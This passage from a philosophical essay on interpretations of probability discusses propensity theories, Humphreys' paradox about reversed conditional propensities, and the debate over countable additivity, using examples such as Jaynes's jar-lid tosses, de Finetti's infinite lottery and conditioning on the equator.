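A long-run theorist cannot easily avoid these single-case values. Rosenthal, in *Karl Popper's propensity interpretation of probability*, points out that a fair die can produce any sequence. The propensity for ten sixes in a row is about 1 in 60 million, not 0, and the run could go on. So the set-up has a strong tendency to produce the right frequency but does not guarantee it. For 10,000 throws, the natural figure for the strength of this tendency is 99%. But the whole series of 10,000 throws is also a single event, which may happen only once, so the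 99% is a single-case probability.

Miller's reply works less well for unrepeatable events. He accepts that we cannot test an isolated claim about a single propensity, but says that the same is true of a body's velocity at one instant. Mechanics is still testable because it describes how velocities change, and the theory of random processes describes how some propensities change, such as those in the spread of a disease. The comparison holds where we have a theory that connects the event to others. We have no such theory for the start of the Second World War, Miller's own example of a unique event, and the state of the universe on which its propensity depended will not recur.

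### Frequency under another name?

If we test propensities only by counting, they may be frequencies. Braithwaite suspected this at Bristol, where he praised Popper for expressing the frequency theory well. Von Mises had called the probability of a six "a physical property of a given die", comparable to its mass, and according to *Facts, Values and Quanta*, there may never have been a pure frequency theorist who would have denied that it is one.

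Vervoort (2026), in *A unified interpretation of probability*, restricts probability to events that do or could recur in similar conditions, and whose frequencies settle down as the trials go on. The conditions include how an experiment starts, its surroundings and how someone observes the result. Vervoort reverses Popper's claim that a frequency theory with conditions attached is really a propensity theory. He considers the propensity theory a "trimmed-down variant" of a detailed frequency theory, because its definitions still mention frequencies and it answers fewer questions. He also sees no relevant difference between the chance that this die will show a six and the chance that this atom will decay in the next hour, because physicists can give either of them a value only by measuring many similar cases.

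This is a good argument against long-run theories, which define propensities by the frequencies they produce, but it is weaker against single-case theories. Suppose that a laboratory makes one atom of a new element and that the atom decays before anyone can make another. Vervoort can give the decay a probability, since the experiment could be repeated, but that probability is a frequency that would appear in trials nobody carries out. A single-case theorist can say that the propensity of the one atom that did exist makes the claim about this frequency true. Vervoort can reply that well-tested laws about other atoms are enough. The two sides then disagree about whether a frequency that never occurs needs something actual to explain it.

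Vervoort is right that we measure the chances of dice and atoms in the same way. But controlling the throw more carefully can change how often a die lands six, while physicists know of no way to change how often undisturbed radium atoms decay.

### Jaynes and the jar lid

Jaynes used this point about control to argue against the whole idea of physical probability. In *Physics of "Random Experiments"* (1994), a draft chapter of his textbook, he attacked the statistician Harald Cramér's view that the probabilities of a die's faces are physical constants of the die. Jaynes thought this view ignored mechanics, because the result also depends on how someone throws the die.

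To show this, Jaynes used the metal lid of a small pickle jar, about 6.7 cm across. One face of the lid is heavier than the other, so it makes a good biased coin. He called the side that most people would expect to land upwards "heads". He tossed the lid about six feet into the air and let it fall on a linoleum floor. A spinning object in free flight keeps its angular momentum, so if he launched the lid with heads up and the angular momentum vertical, heads stayed uppermost all the way down, even when the lid wobbled so much that it seemed to tumble.

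| How he tossed the lid | Tosses | Heads |
|---|---|---|
| Heads uppermost throughout the flight | 100 | 99 |
| Tails uppermost throughout the flight | 50 | 0 |
| So that it spun on its edge before falling over | 100 | 0 |
| Turning over and over about a horizontal axis | 100 | 54 |

The same lid gave heads nearly always, never, or about half the time, depending on how it was tossed. Jaynes concluded that the lid has no probability of heads, and that there is "no such thing" as a physical probability. He thought appealing to a fair toss to find the true probability was circular, because he could see no way to define a fair toss except as one that gives heads with the expected frequency.

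The experiment refutes the view that the probability belongs to the coin, and it counts against Peirce, at least if the die's "would-be" is supposed to be independent of how someone throws it. It does not refute Popper, who said the propensity belongs to the tossing. He could read Jaynes's table as a list of four set-ups, each with its own propensity. He would not need to define a fair toss, because he does not need any method to reveal a single true probability for the lid.

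Jaynes had a second argument, which does apply to Popper. Once we understand how an experiment works, the probability of each result becomes the probability of the starting conditions that lead to it. Those conditions have earlier causes, so the same question arises about them, and so on. In the last row of the table, for example, each toss had some exact speed, spin and height. If we describe the set-up as "turning over and over", the frequency of heads is about 54%. If we also fixed the speed, spin and height exactly, mechanics would give either heads every time or tails every time. The propensity of the set-up therefore depends on how much of the toss we include in its description. The propensity theorist has to choose that description, much as the frequency theorist had to choose a class for each event.

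Miller suggests stopping when conditions are controlled so well that nothing we can do would change the frequencies any further. A half-silvered mirror reflects half the light and lets the other half through, and nobody knows how to sort the individual photons, the particles of light, to get different proportions. Miller's test works for mirrors, but for coins the stopping point depends on who is tossing, since Jaynes could choose the result after ten practice throws and most people could not.

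### What determinism leaves

Determinism is the view that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens later. Miller accepts that if determinism is true, all single-case propensities are 0 or 1. A ball falling through a board of pins would have a propensity of 1 to bounce exactly as it does at each pin. We could still speak of a probability of 1/2 for a bounce to the left, but Miller says that stable statistics would then define it, which would be a return to frequencies.

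This creates a problem for Popper's own example. He was certain that the true probability of a six on each fair throw was 1/6. If dice obey deterministic laws, though, each throw had a single-case propensity of 0 or 1, depending on how the die left the hand, and the 1/6 must belong to a less detailed description, "a throw of a fair die". Popper denied determinism and thought that belief in it had long kept people from accepting propensities. But the example seems just as convincing to someone who believes that dice are deterministic, so it supports a probability for a kind of throw rather than for each individual throw.

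In *Some further remarks on propensity*, Patrick Suppes noted that people speak of propensities in very different ways even within classical mechanics, and doubted that any single deep theory could cover them all.

Another way to keep physical probabilities in a deterministic world is to stop thinking of them as tendencies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the "best-system" view, which David Lewis developed. On this view, the laws of nature are the statements of whichever true theory best combines simplicity with strength, meaning how much the theory covers. If the theories include probabilities, the choice between them also depends on how well those probabilities fit what actually happens, and the probabilities in the best theory are the chances. Lewis thought that chances between 0 and 1 were incompatible with determinism. Barry Loewer disagrees, because the best theory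 might include a probability for each way the world could have started. A coin could then have a 1/2 chance of heads even though its exact starting state settles the result. Such a chance summarises the pattern of events in the world rather than describing a tendency in the coin or the toss.

Whether a radium atom has a propensity of 1/2 to decay within 1,600 years depends on whether its decay has a hidden cause. Jaynes suspected that it does. His example was light falling on a metal surface, which sometimes knocks out an electron and sometimes does not. He argued that a biologist who saw an effect follow a cause only some of the time would look for a second cause, and that quantum physicists had given up looking. Some physicists did keep looking, however. David Bohm worked out deterministic laws which, given a suitable probability for the starting conditions, yield the same predictions as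 standard quantum mechanics. If Bohm's account is right, the atom's single-case propensity to decay within 1,600 years is 0 or 1, and the 1/2 reflects the range of states in which a radium atom can start. If the decay has no hidden cause, the atom can have the kind of propensity that Popper wanted. We cannot settle the question by counting decays, because both accounts predict the same counts.

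## Do propensities obey the rules of probability?

Even if some set-ups have propensities, probabilities can measure them only if propensities obey the rules of probability. In 1985 the philosopher Paul Humphreys argued that they do not, because a tendency runs only from a cause to its effect, while a conditional probability can always be reversed.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with a medical test. An ill patient may well have a tendency to test positive, and in our example 90% would measure its strength. Bayes' theorem then gives a 15% probability that someone who tests positive is ill. But a positive result has no tendency to have come from an ill patient, because the result did nothing to produce the illness. The 15% therefore seems to be a probability but not a propensity.

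In *A Critique of Empiricist Propensity Theories*, Suárez traces the problem to Salmon, who raised it in 1979. In Salmon's example, someone shot in the head has a propensity of 3/4 to die, but a dead person has no propensity to have been shot.

### The photon and the mirror

Humphreys derived a contradiction from the puzzle. In his example, a source sends a photon towards a half-silvered mirror, and nothing determines in advance what the photon will do. The argument works for almost any numbers, so the following will do.

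1. At the start, the photon has a propensity of 0.8 to reach the mirror.
2. If it reaches the mirror, it has a propensity of 0.5 to pass through.
3. If it misses the mirror, it has a propensity of 0 to pass through.
4. Whether the photon passes makes no difference to its propensity to reach the mirror, because reaching the mirror comes first. That propensity is 0.8 if the photon passes and 0.8 if it does not.
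5. There is such a thing as the propensity to have reached the mirror, given that the photon passed.
6. Propensities obey the rules of probability.

Humphreys calls the fourth assumption conditional independence. By the sum and product rules, the photon's propensity to pass through the mirror is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.4. By Bayes' theorem, its propensity to have reached the mirror, given that it passed through, is then 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.4 = 1, but by conditional independence it is 0.8. The product rule also gives conflicting values without Bayes' theorem. The propensity to reach the mirror and pass through it is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 if we take the events in the order they happen, and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 if we take them in reverse.

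Humphreys accepts that anyone who sees a photon come through the mirror can be certain that it reached the mirror. This may make 1 seem the obvious value, but his question is about a physical tendency, not about what we can infer. Schwarz, in *Conditional probabilities and Humphreys' Paradox*, illustrates the difference by imagining a change to the mirror's opacity. If we painted the mirror black, no photon would pass through, but each would still have a propensity of 0.8 to reach it.

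### Four meanings of "given"

In *Some Considerations on Conditional Chances*, his 2004 reply to critics, Humphreys noted that people had been discussing several versions of the paradox under one name. They disagreed about what "given" means when the condition is the later of the two events. Suppose the doctor draws a person at random, with a 1% propensity to pick someone ill, and then tests them. The table shows what "the propensity to have picked an ill person, given a positive test" could mean.

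| Possible meaning | Value |
|---|---|
| How strongly the positive test influenced the draw | 0 |
| The draw's own tendency, which nothing after the draw can change | 1% |
| The propensity as it stands once the result is in, when the person is already either ill or well | 0 or 1 |
| The propensity to pick an ill person who tests positive, as a share of the propensity to get a positive test at all | 0.9/5.85, or about 15% |

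Only the last meaning agrees with Bayes' theorem. The second is conditional independence again, and the philosopher Peter Milne used the third in his 1986 version of the paradox. Humphreys says that Milne's version also contradicts Bayes' theorem for the photon, but this is doubtful. A photon that has passed must have reached the mirror, so both methods give a probability of 1, and the medical test is a better example of the contradiction.

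The first meaning has the most drastic result, as Swinburne (2002) explained in *Bayes's Theorem*. If a later event has a propensity of 0 to bring about an earlier one, then by the product rule the earlier event also has a propensity of 0 to bring about the later one. For the photon, 0.5 × 0.8 would have to equal 0 × 0.4. Nothing would then have any propensity to cause anything, which is absurd, so anyone who reads "given" this way has to give up the usual rules.

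### A propensity of the whole set-up

Miller defended conditional propensities against Humphreys and Milne in *Single-case probabilities* (1991) and later explained the fourth meaning in detail. On his account, every propensity in the example belongs to the world at one time, before the source emits the photon. Conditioning on the photon passing means considering, at that time, only the ways the world could develop in which the photon passes. The world has a propensity of 0.4 to develop so that the photon reaches the mirror and passes, and the same propensity to develop so that it passes. The conditional propensity for the photon to reach the mirror, given that it passes, is therefore 0.4/0.4 = 1. Miller thus rejects conditional independence and keeps the other five assumptions.

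McCurdy (1996), in *Humphrey's paradox and the interpretation of inverse conditional propensities*, also rejects conditional independence, and argues that the value of 1 follows from the physical arrangement, without Bayes' theorem, because the apparatus cannot produce a photon that passes through the mirror without producing one that reaches it. McCurdy thinks conditional independence fails because reaching the mirror and passing through it have common causes in the apparatus, which act before the photon arrives.

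Humphreys answered the point about common causes with another example. A radioactive source is surrounded by a detector that misses some particles and is shielded from all other radiation. Radioactive decay is random, so nothing before an emission could be a common cause of the emission and its detection. Humphreys thinks it evident that a later detection does not change the propensity for emission.

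This is a fair reply to McCurdy's explanation, but it doesn't affect Miller's ratio. If the source has a propensity of 0.8 to emit a particle in a certain second and the detector catches half of what the source emits, the set-up has a propensity of 0.4 to produce a particle that the detector catches, and the same propensity to produce a detection. The ratio is 1 whether or not anything caused the emission.

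Humphreys concluded that a version of the paradox arises on each of the four meanings. For Miller's meaning, he had to treat conditional independence as true. But he defined Miller's conditional propensity as a ratio that makes conditional independence false, so no contradiction arises on that meaning.

Humphreys has a better objection, that Miller's solution gives up too much. He says it leaves us with "conditional probabilities but only absolute propensities". The ratio compares two propensities of the starting set-up and doesn't describe how one event affects another, but many people liked propensities because they were supposed to describe what produces an outcome.

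Miller can still connect some conditional propensities to real tendencies. Once the photon reaches the mirror, the new situation has its own propensity of 0.5 to let the photon through, which equals the ratio at the start, 0.4/0.8. So a conditional propensity that runs forwards in time describes a tendency that will exist if the condition comes true. This is not true of one that runs backwards, such as the 15%. Before the draw, the 15% is a ratio of two propensities. After the positive result, the patient is already ill or well, and Miller accepts that the propensity is then 0 or 1. So the 15% is no longer a propensity of anything when the doctor needs it to assess this patient.

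### Counting frisbees

In *Varieties of propensity*, Gillies answered the paradox with his long-run theory, on which propensities are tendencies to produce certain frequencies. He used an example from the philosophers John Earman and Wesley Salmon, in which a factory has two machines. The first makes 800 frisbees a day, 1% of them defective, and the second makes 200 a day, 2% of them defective. The first machine therefore makes 8 defective frisbees a day and the second makes 4, so the probability that a defective frisbee came from the first machine is 8/12, or 2/3.

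Gillies explains the 2/3 without any influence backwards in time. Suppose someone picks a frisbee at random every day and records it only if it is defective. This set-up tends to produce a record in which about two thirds of the frisbees come from the first machine. Conditional independence fails here too, because the first machine makes 80% of all frisbees but only 67% of the defective ones.

The calculation is correct, but a frequency theorist could accept it too. Humphreys objects that the calculation brings back the problem propensities were supposed to solve, because the number again applies to a class of cases, the days with a defective frisbee, and not to the particular frisbee in the doctor's or the inspector's hand.

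Suárez considers a stricter version, inspired by Gillies, in which the only conditional probabilities that count as propensities are those whose condition is simply the repeatable set-up. The probability of dying after a shot to the head would then be a propensity if the shot is part of the set-up, but the probability of having been shot, given death, would not. Suárez replies with an example. Over ten years, he flew to North America with a frequency of 0.9 in spring and 0.4 over all seasons. Since spring is a quarter of the year, Bayes' theorem makes the probability that it is spring, given that he flies, 0.9 × 0.25 / 0.4, or about 0.56. The 0.9 looks like a propensity because spring makes him travel, but the 0.56 doesn't, since his travel plans do not affect the seasons. However, the stricter version cannot count the 0.9 as a propensity either, because he flies all year round and so spring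 is not part of the repeatable set-up.

The example also shows that time order doesn't cause the trouble. Suárez flies during the spring, yet the two numbers still differ in kind because only one follows the direction of causation. Gillies can keep both numbers if he treats them as frequencies that a set-up tends to produce, but then his propensities have nothing to do with causation.

### Different rules

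Other philosophers keep the causal meaning but drop the assumption that propensities obey the usual rules. James Fetzer treats a propensity as the strength of a causal influence, and with Donald Nute he developed a "probabilistic causal calculus", which looks quite different from Kolmogorov's, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Humphreys also rejects the usual rules for propensities. In 1985 he suggested that the rules of probability are contingent, true of some subjects and false of others, and in 2004 he concluded that probability theory is not a universal theory of chance. Miller agrees that whether propensities obey the rules is a "factual matter", but he thinks they can.

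The position is consistent, and geometry is an encouraging precedent, since physicists found by measurement that real space does not quite obey Euclid's axioms. But it is hard to say what measurement could show that the photon's reversed propensity is 0.8 and not 1. In 10,000 runs of the experiment, about 4,000 photons would pass, and all of them would have reached the mirror. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock makes a similar point about comparing propensities to electric charge. Physicists learned from experiments that like charges repel, but he asks what experiment could show whether propensities add.

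The conflict is also smaller than talk of a new calculus suggests, because conditional independence conflicts with the rules only when we condition on a later event. If we take events in the order they happen, the product rule gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and Humphreys does not object to this. Miller's test of a die, which needs the propensities for long series of throws, applies the rules only to events taken in this order.

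There is a more conservative way to change the rules. Lyon (2014), in *From Kolmogorov, to Popper, to Renyi*, points out that propensity theorists could adopt the axioms Alfréd Rényi proposed in 1955, which start from conditional probabilities and allow one to exist without its reverse. We can then say that the photon has a propensity to pass, given that it reaches the mirror, but no propensity at all to have reached the mirror, given that it passed. This rejects the fifth assumption, so the contradiction cannot arise.

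Lyon thinks that the solution works for the paradox as Humphreys posed it, but that the paradox is a special case of a wider problem. Many pairs of events have no propensity relation in either direction, yet Kolmogorov's, Popper's and Rényi's axioms all sometimes require a conditional probability between them. For example, a die thrown in Oxford has no tendency to produce any result in a die thrown in Sydney, or vice versa. But if a single set of Kolmogorov's probabilities covers both dice, it must include a probability of a six in Sydney given a six in Oxford, which is 1/6.

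This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks a conditional propensity measures an influence, because there is no influence for the 1/6 to measure. It is harmless on Miller's account, where the 1/6 is only the ratio of 1/36 to 1/6, both of which are propensities of the world before either throw.

### Propensities that are not probabilities

Suárez thinks the replies so far share the mistake of accepting what he calls the identity thesis, that every objective probability is a propensity and every propensity is a probability. Salmon's shooting is a counterexample to the first claim, since the probability that a dead person was shot is well defined but isn't a propensity. Suárez uses Humphreys' photon as a counterexample to the second.

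He argues that conditional independence is plausible for propensities but false for probabilities. Two events can be statistically connected without either influencing the other. For example, a falling barometer makes a storm more probable but does not cause one. Similarly, the probability that the photon reached the mirror can depend on whether it later passed, even though passing had no effect on whether it reached the mirror. If conditional independence holds for propensities but not for probabilities, they are different quantities, and we can keep Kolmogorov's rules for probabilities without expecting propensities to obey them.

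On Suárez's account, propensities explain probabilities. The source has a propensity that appears as a 0.8 probability that the photon will reach the mirror. When the photon arrives at the mirror, a propensity arises that appears as a 0.5 probability that it will pass. This account does not imply a propensity to have reached the mirror, so no contradiction arises. Suárez traces the idea to Peirce in *Propensities and pragmatism* (2013).

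We still need a way to write the connection down. Suárez (2017), in *The Chances of Propensities*, proposes attaching the propensity to the whole probability function as a label. Each propensity then has its own function, just as a fair die and a loaded die each have their own table of probabilities. The propensity is not an event in the table, so Bayes' theorem cannot be used to calculate its probability given an outcome. Suárez rejects writing the connection as an "if" statement because, on the usual logical meaning of "if", both "if the coin is fair, the chance of heads is 1/2" and "if the coin is fair, the chance of heads is 1/10" are true of every coin that is not fair.

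Schwarz has a simpler diagnosis, in which none of the six assumptions is false but "given" changes its meaning between them. Conditional independence is about changing the set-up, and it holds because the photon reaches the mirror with probability 0.8 whatever we do to the mirror. The value of 1 is the share of passing photons that reached the mirror in one unchanged set-up. If we put the set-up in a label and keep "given" for ratios, both statements are true. This seems to resolve the contradiction, and it fits Miller's account closely. It leaves open whether physical influence, Humphreys' main interest, needs its own measure.

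Suárez's solution is tidy, but it means that probabilities no longer measure propensities. On his view, the 0.8 is not the photon's propensity, because the propensity explains the 0.8. He says he is neutral about what the chances themselves are, so we would need another interpretation of the 0.8, or at least an account of chance on which chances are not tendencies.

### Chance as a guide to belief

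There is a quite different reason to think that chances obey the rules, which comes from the job they do in our thinking. If you are sure that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, you ought to be 50% confident that it will. David Lewis made this into a principle in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980) and named it the Principal Principle. Let X be the statement that, at time t, the chance of A is x. Let E be any evidence that is admissible at t, in a sense explained below, and let C be any reasonable starting credences. According to the notes *Lewis on chance*, Lewis's first version of the principle is about these items, and it requires that

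C(A | X and E) = x.

One of Lewis's examples shows how strong this is. Suppose a coin has an off-centre weight and has landed heads in 86 of 100 earlier tosses, and people have tossed many duplicates of it thousands of times and got about 90% heads. If you are nevertheless sure that the chance of heads on this toss is 50%, your credence in heads should also be 50%. The record of past tosses is evidence about the chance, so once you are sure of the chance, the record should not change your credence.

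Evidence is inadmissible when it gives you information about the outcome other than through its chance. If a friend watches the coin land and phones to say it was heads, you should believe them, even though the chance of heads before the toss was 50%.

Lewis argues that chances obey the rules of probability because rational credences do. Someone who knows all the chances in a set-up, and has no inadmissible evidence, should have credences equal to those chances. If the chances of reaching and missing the mirror were 0.8 and 0.3, a person with matching credences would be incoherent, and a bettor could make a Dutch book against that person. The argument depends on the earlier case for coherent credences, and it supports the sum rule only for finitely many alternatives.

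This gives the photon a value of 1, which contradicts conditional independence. A person who knows the set-up has a credence of 0.4 that the photon will reach the mirror and pass, and 0.4 that it will pass, so their credence that it reached the mirror, given that it passed, is 1. Suppose they used 0.8 instead, and sold a ticket for 0.8 that pays 1 if the photon reached the mirror and is refunded if it does not pass. They would lose 0.2 whenever a photon passed and break even otherwise.

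The exception for inadmissible evidence also explains why 0.8 was tempting. The chance at the start that the photon would reach the mirror was 0.8, and nothing later changes that. But news that the photon passed is inadmissible at the start, because it reveals that the photon reached the mirror, whatever the chance of that was. Someone who hears the news should therefore be certain that the photon reached the mirror. Conditional independence sounds true because later events don't change the initial chance. It leads to a contradiction because it uses that chance as the probability that the photon reached the mirror given that it passed, which should be 1.

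Humphreys set aside Lewis's principle in 2004. He regards propensities as objective features of the world and dislikes the idea that subjective probabilities constrain them, though he grants that ignoring how the world is can ruin a gambler. He is right that our credences cannot force physical quantities to obey the rules of probability. But Lewis's argument concerns only quantities that our credences ought to match. Some physical tendencies may break the rules, but nobody could sensibly set their confidence equal to them.

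The argument's weak point is the word "admissible". Meacham (2005) complains in *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance* that there is no agreement on what admissible evidence is, and that what the principle requires depends on the answer. If we called evidence inadmissible whenever the principle gave a bad result, the principle could never fail and would be uninformative. The phone call and the photon are clear cases, though, and the argument needs only that some people know the chances and have no inadmissible evidence. Meacham also objects that Lewis's chances depend on a direction of time that some physical theories of chance do not have.

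The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that "propensity" may refer both to chances that guide credences and obey the rules of probability, and to causal tendencies that behave differently. Humphreys' paradox is a good reason to separate them. It refutes the view that every conditional probability measures how strongly one event tends to produce another, but not Miller's view that a set-up has propensities for its possible outcomes, and for combinations of them, that obey all the rules. In the medical test, a propensity theorist can keep the 90% as a tendency of ill patients to test positive. The 15% was a ratio of propensities before the doctor drew a patient, but once the result is in, it can only measure what the doctor should believe or what the evidence supports.

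## Do the readings disagree about any of the rules?

Defenders of the five readings agree on the basic rules of probability, at least for finitely many statements and conditions with a positive probability, except that causal tendencies may break these rules, as Humphreys' paradox suggests. They disagree about the rules for infinitely many alternatives, conditions of probability 0, evidence too vague for a single number, and statements that do not follow ordinary logic.

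### A lottery with infinitely many tickets

If a lottery has a ticket for every whole number and every ticket has the same probability of winning, that probability must be 0. If it were one in a million, the first two million tickets would have a total probability of 2, and any other positive number would also give a total above 1 for enough tickets. But some ticket has to win, so all the tickets together have probability 1.

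The ordinary sum rule allows a fair lottery with tickets numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, because it covers only finitely many tickets at a time. Countable additivity forbids it, because each ticket would have probability 0, and infinitely many zeros add up to 0, not 1. Kolmogorov stated an equivalent requirement. If each event in an infinite sequence includes the next, and no outcome belongs to all of them, their probabilities must approach 0. "The winning number is above 10", "above 100", "above 1,000" and so on form such a sequence, since no number is above every limit, but in the fair lottery each of these events has probability 1.

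Kolmogorov adopted the axiom of countable additivity for practical reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he regarded infinite models as idealisations of real random processes, and said that he limited himself arbitrarily to those that satisfy the axiom. *Beyond finite additivity* (Howson, 2024) explains that mathematicians need it to prove theorems such as the strong law of large numbers, which implies that the share of heads in endless tosses of a fair coin converges to 1/2 with probability 1.

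De Finetti refused to accept countable additivity as a general rule. Regazzini (2012), in *The origins of de Finetti's critique of countable additivity*, traces this position to de Finetti's work around 1930. We may spread probability evenly over the faces of a die or the points of a line one metre long, and de Finetti saw no reason to forbid an even spread over the whole numbers, as in a lottery with one ticket for each number. Countable additivity forbids this, because it requires some finite set of tickets to have more than 99% of the total probability. For example, if the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the first seven tickets have more than 99%. De Finetti thought a formal axiom should be "neutral with respect to the evaluations" and leave such opinions to the person. According to *De Finetti, countable additivity, consistency and coherence*, he often described the true requirements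 of consistency as logical ones, and this axiom seemed to him to go beyond them.

### Infinitely many bets

Having a credence of 0 in every ticket of the fair lottery seems to violate de Finetti's own standard of coherence. Someone with these credences will promise, for free, to pay 1 if ticket 7 wins, and will do the same for any other ticket. A bettor who collects a promise on every ticket is certain to receive 1.

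De Finetti knew this, and replied that a Dutch book argument assumes bets are fair together if each is fair alone, which is only roughly true because people dislike risk. He thought the approximation was good enough for the sum and product rules, which need at most three small bets, but saw no reason to extend it to infinitely many. He therefore called credences coherent if no *finite* set of bets guarantees a loss.

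A puzzle from the philosopher Vann McGee supports his caution. Lopez-Wild's *Countable Dutch Book Arguments* describes a series of bets on a fair coin, and the table shows what a person gains from them.

| Bet | First tails on toss 1 | First tails on toss 2 | First tails on toss 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | −4 | +12 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | −12 | +32 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −32 |
| All later bets | 0 | 0 | 0 |
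| Total | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The three columns have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, so each of the first three bets has an average gain of 1, as does every later bet. Yet anyone who accepts all the bets loses 1, no matter when the first tails comes or whether it comes at all. This person's credences are countably additive, and nobody would call them irrational, so being open to an infinite Dutch book can't always be a fault.

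Lopez-Wild answers that McGee's stakes grow without limit. Drawing on lecture notes by the statistician David Freedman, he allows an infinite series of bets only if the running total stays within some fixed limit. Under this restriction, people are open to a Dutch book exactly when their credences are not countably additive. The promises about the lottery meet the restriction, since the running loss never exceeds 1.

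He also argues, more theoretically, that McGee's bets should be excluded because the early stages of the series are a bad guide to the whole. The first n bets have an average gain of n, but the full series has an average gain of −1. The lottery promises have the same defect, though. By the person's own credences, the first n promises have an average gain of 0 for every n, while all of them together have an average gain of −1. So the argument depends on the limit to the stakes. That limit is realistic, because nobody has unlimited money. But nobody can make infinitely many bets either, and de Finetti could fairly ask why we should respect one of these facts and ignore the other.

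### Knowing the answer in advance

The mathematician Lester Dubins raised a better objection to the lottery with de Finetti. As Howson tells it, a device is about to display a whole number, and you are 50% confident in each of two hypotheses. Hypothesis A is that the device runs the fair lottery. Hypothesis B is that it displays 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8 and so on.

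If it displays 5, which had probability 1/32 under B and 0 under A, Bayes' theorem makes you certain of B. Any other number would do the same. So you already know that you will soon be certain of B, yet you are only 50% confident in it now. You would pay 50 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if A is true, then sell it back for nothing whatever number appeared. This guaranteed loss takes two trades, not infinitely many.

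De Finetti admitted that the example looked paradoxical, but compared it to other surprises about the infinite that we eventually get used to. Howson calls this reply disingenuous. He proposes a rule weaker than countable additivity: if every statement on an endless list has probability 1, so does the statement that they are all true. He defends it as a matter of logic, since we expect whatever follows from certain premises to be certain too. His rule excludes the lottery, because "ticket 1 loses", "ticket 2 loses" and so on would each have probability 1 although they can't all be true. He leaves open whether we should also adopt countable additivity. Bartha (2004), in *Countable Additivity and the de Finetti Lottery*, argues instead that a slight generalisation of the betting framework lets us keep both the lottery and Dutch book reasoning.

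Howson and de Finetti both take probability to be degree of belief, but they disagree about whether consistency should cover infinitely many statements at once. The degree-of-belief reading therefore doesn't decide that question.

### Limits last

Jaynes thought that both sides had started in the wrong place. In *Paradoxes of Probability Theory* (1994), a draft chapter of his textbook, he advised doing the arithmetic on finite sets first and letting them grow only at the end. This removes the paradox in Dubins's example. If the lottery has a million tickets, each has probability one in a million under A.

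| Number displayed | Probability of it under B | Resulting probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 0.003% |
| 20 | about 1 in a million | 51% |
| 30 | about 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

Small numbers favour B and large ones favour A. If the lottery is real, the number will almost certainly be far above 20, so you will almost certainly find out. With a billion tickets, the changeover from B to A comes at about 30. The paradox arises if we fix the number displayed, add tickets until the changeover has moved past it, and do this for every number in turn.

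For the same reason, Jaynes held that "What is the probability that an integer is even?" has no answer until we say how to build up the set of integers. If we take the numbers from 1 to N and let N grow, the answer is 1/2, but other ways of building the set give any answer we like. He considered de Finetti's position a roundabout way of letting infinitely many zeros add up to 1, and was surprised to find himself siding with Kolmogorov on nearly all technical questions. His approach cannot describe a fair lottery over all the whole numbers, but that seems a small loss because nobody could hold one.

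The frequency reading breaks the axiom for a different reason. In the sequence 1, 2, 3, ..., each number appears once, so its limiting frequency is 0, but the limiting frequency of "a whole number" is 1. Von Mises required random sequences, and this one is not random, but we get the same limiting frequencies by picking the first result at random from the numbers up to 1, the second from the numbers up to 2, the third from the numbers up to 3, and so on. Von Mises accepted Kolmogorov's axioms, but his definition of probability does not guarantee this one, so here the meaning given to probability does affect the rule.

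Countable additivity is less open to doubt for propensities. *Chance and the Continuum Hypothesis* (2021) points out that nearly all the well-known doubts about the axiom concern credences. To raise them about chances, we would need a random process with infinitely many equally likely outcomes that we could list one by one, and a person's willingness to imagine such a process does not show that one is possible.

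### A point on the equator

Suppose we choose a point at random on a perfectly spherical globe, so that equal areas have equal probabilities. If the point is on the equator, the probability that it is in the Western Hemisphere is surely 1/2. But a line has no area, so the equator has probability 0, and Kolmogorov's ratio gives 0/0. Hájek, in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, concludes from such cases that the ratio is not an adequate analysis of conditional probability.

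Popper avoided the ratio by starting from conditional probabilities. Whiting (2014), in *Applying Popper's Probability*, sets out his axioms, and three of them do most of the work:

- P(A and B|C) is never greater than P(A|C).
- P(A and B|C) = P(A|B and C) × P(B|C).
- P(A|B) + P(not A|B) = 1, unless B is a statement, such as a contradiction, on which everything has probability 1.

For the equator, the second axiom requires 0 = P(west|equator) × 0, which is true whatever the value of P(west|equator). So Popper's axioms permit the answer 1/2, but they also permit 1/10. Whiting makes the stronger complaint that in Popper's system a point on the equator is certain to be in the west and also certain to be in the east. But this follows only from an axiom that Whiting added, which treats every condition of probability 0 as Popper treats contradictions, even though a point can lie on the equator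 without contradiction.

Popper wanted to allow conditions with probability 0 because he believed that any law covering infinitely many cases has probability 0, and he still wanted to say what would be probable if the law were true. In Laplace's calculation, for example, the probability that the sun will rise forever is 0. The ratio is then undefined for tomorrow's sunrise given that law, whereas Popper's axioms make the sunrise certain. His motive concerned scientific theories and had little to do with propensities. According to *The axiomatic melting pot*, the mathematician Pankraz had already published axioms for two-place probabilities in the 1930s.

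Rényi's axioms also start from conditional probabilities, but only for a chosen list of conditions. They handle the lottery elegantly. If we put every finite set of tickets on the list, then ticket 7 has probability 1/10 given that the winner is among the first ten, and 1/1,000 given that it is among the first thousand. These numbers obey the product rule, and the probabilities given each condition on the list are countably additive. The lottery is fair, and we never have to give ticket 7 an unconditional probability.

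These axioms don't determine which value to choose, and for some questions about the equator there is no obvious choice. Suppose we want the probability that the point is within 30 degrees of longitude 0 or longitude 180, given that it is on the equator. Since that condition has probability 0, we can try conditioning on a region with a small positive area and letting it shrink towards the equator.

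- If we use a thin band of constant width, all longitudes are equally probable and the answer is 120/360, or 1/3.
- If we use two thin slices, like segments of an orange, with their tips at 90 degrees east and 90 degrees west, they are widest near longitudes 0 and 180. The answer is then 1/2.

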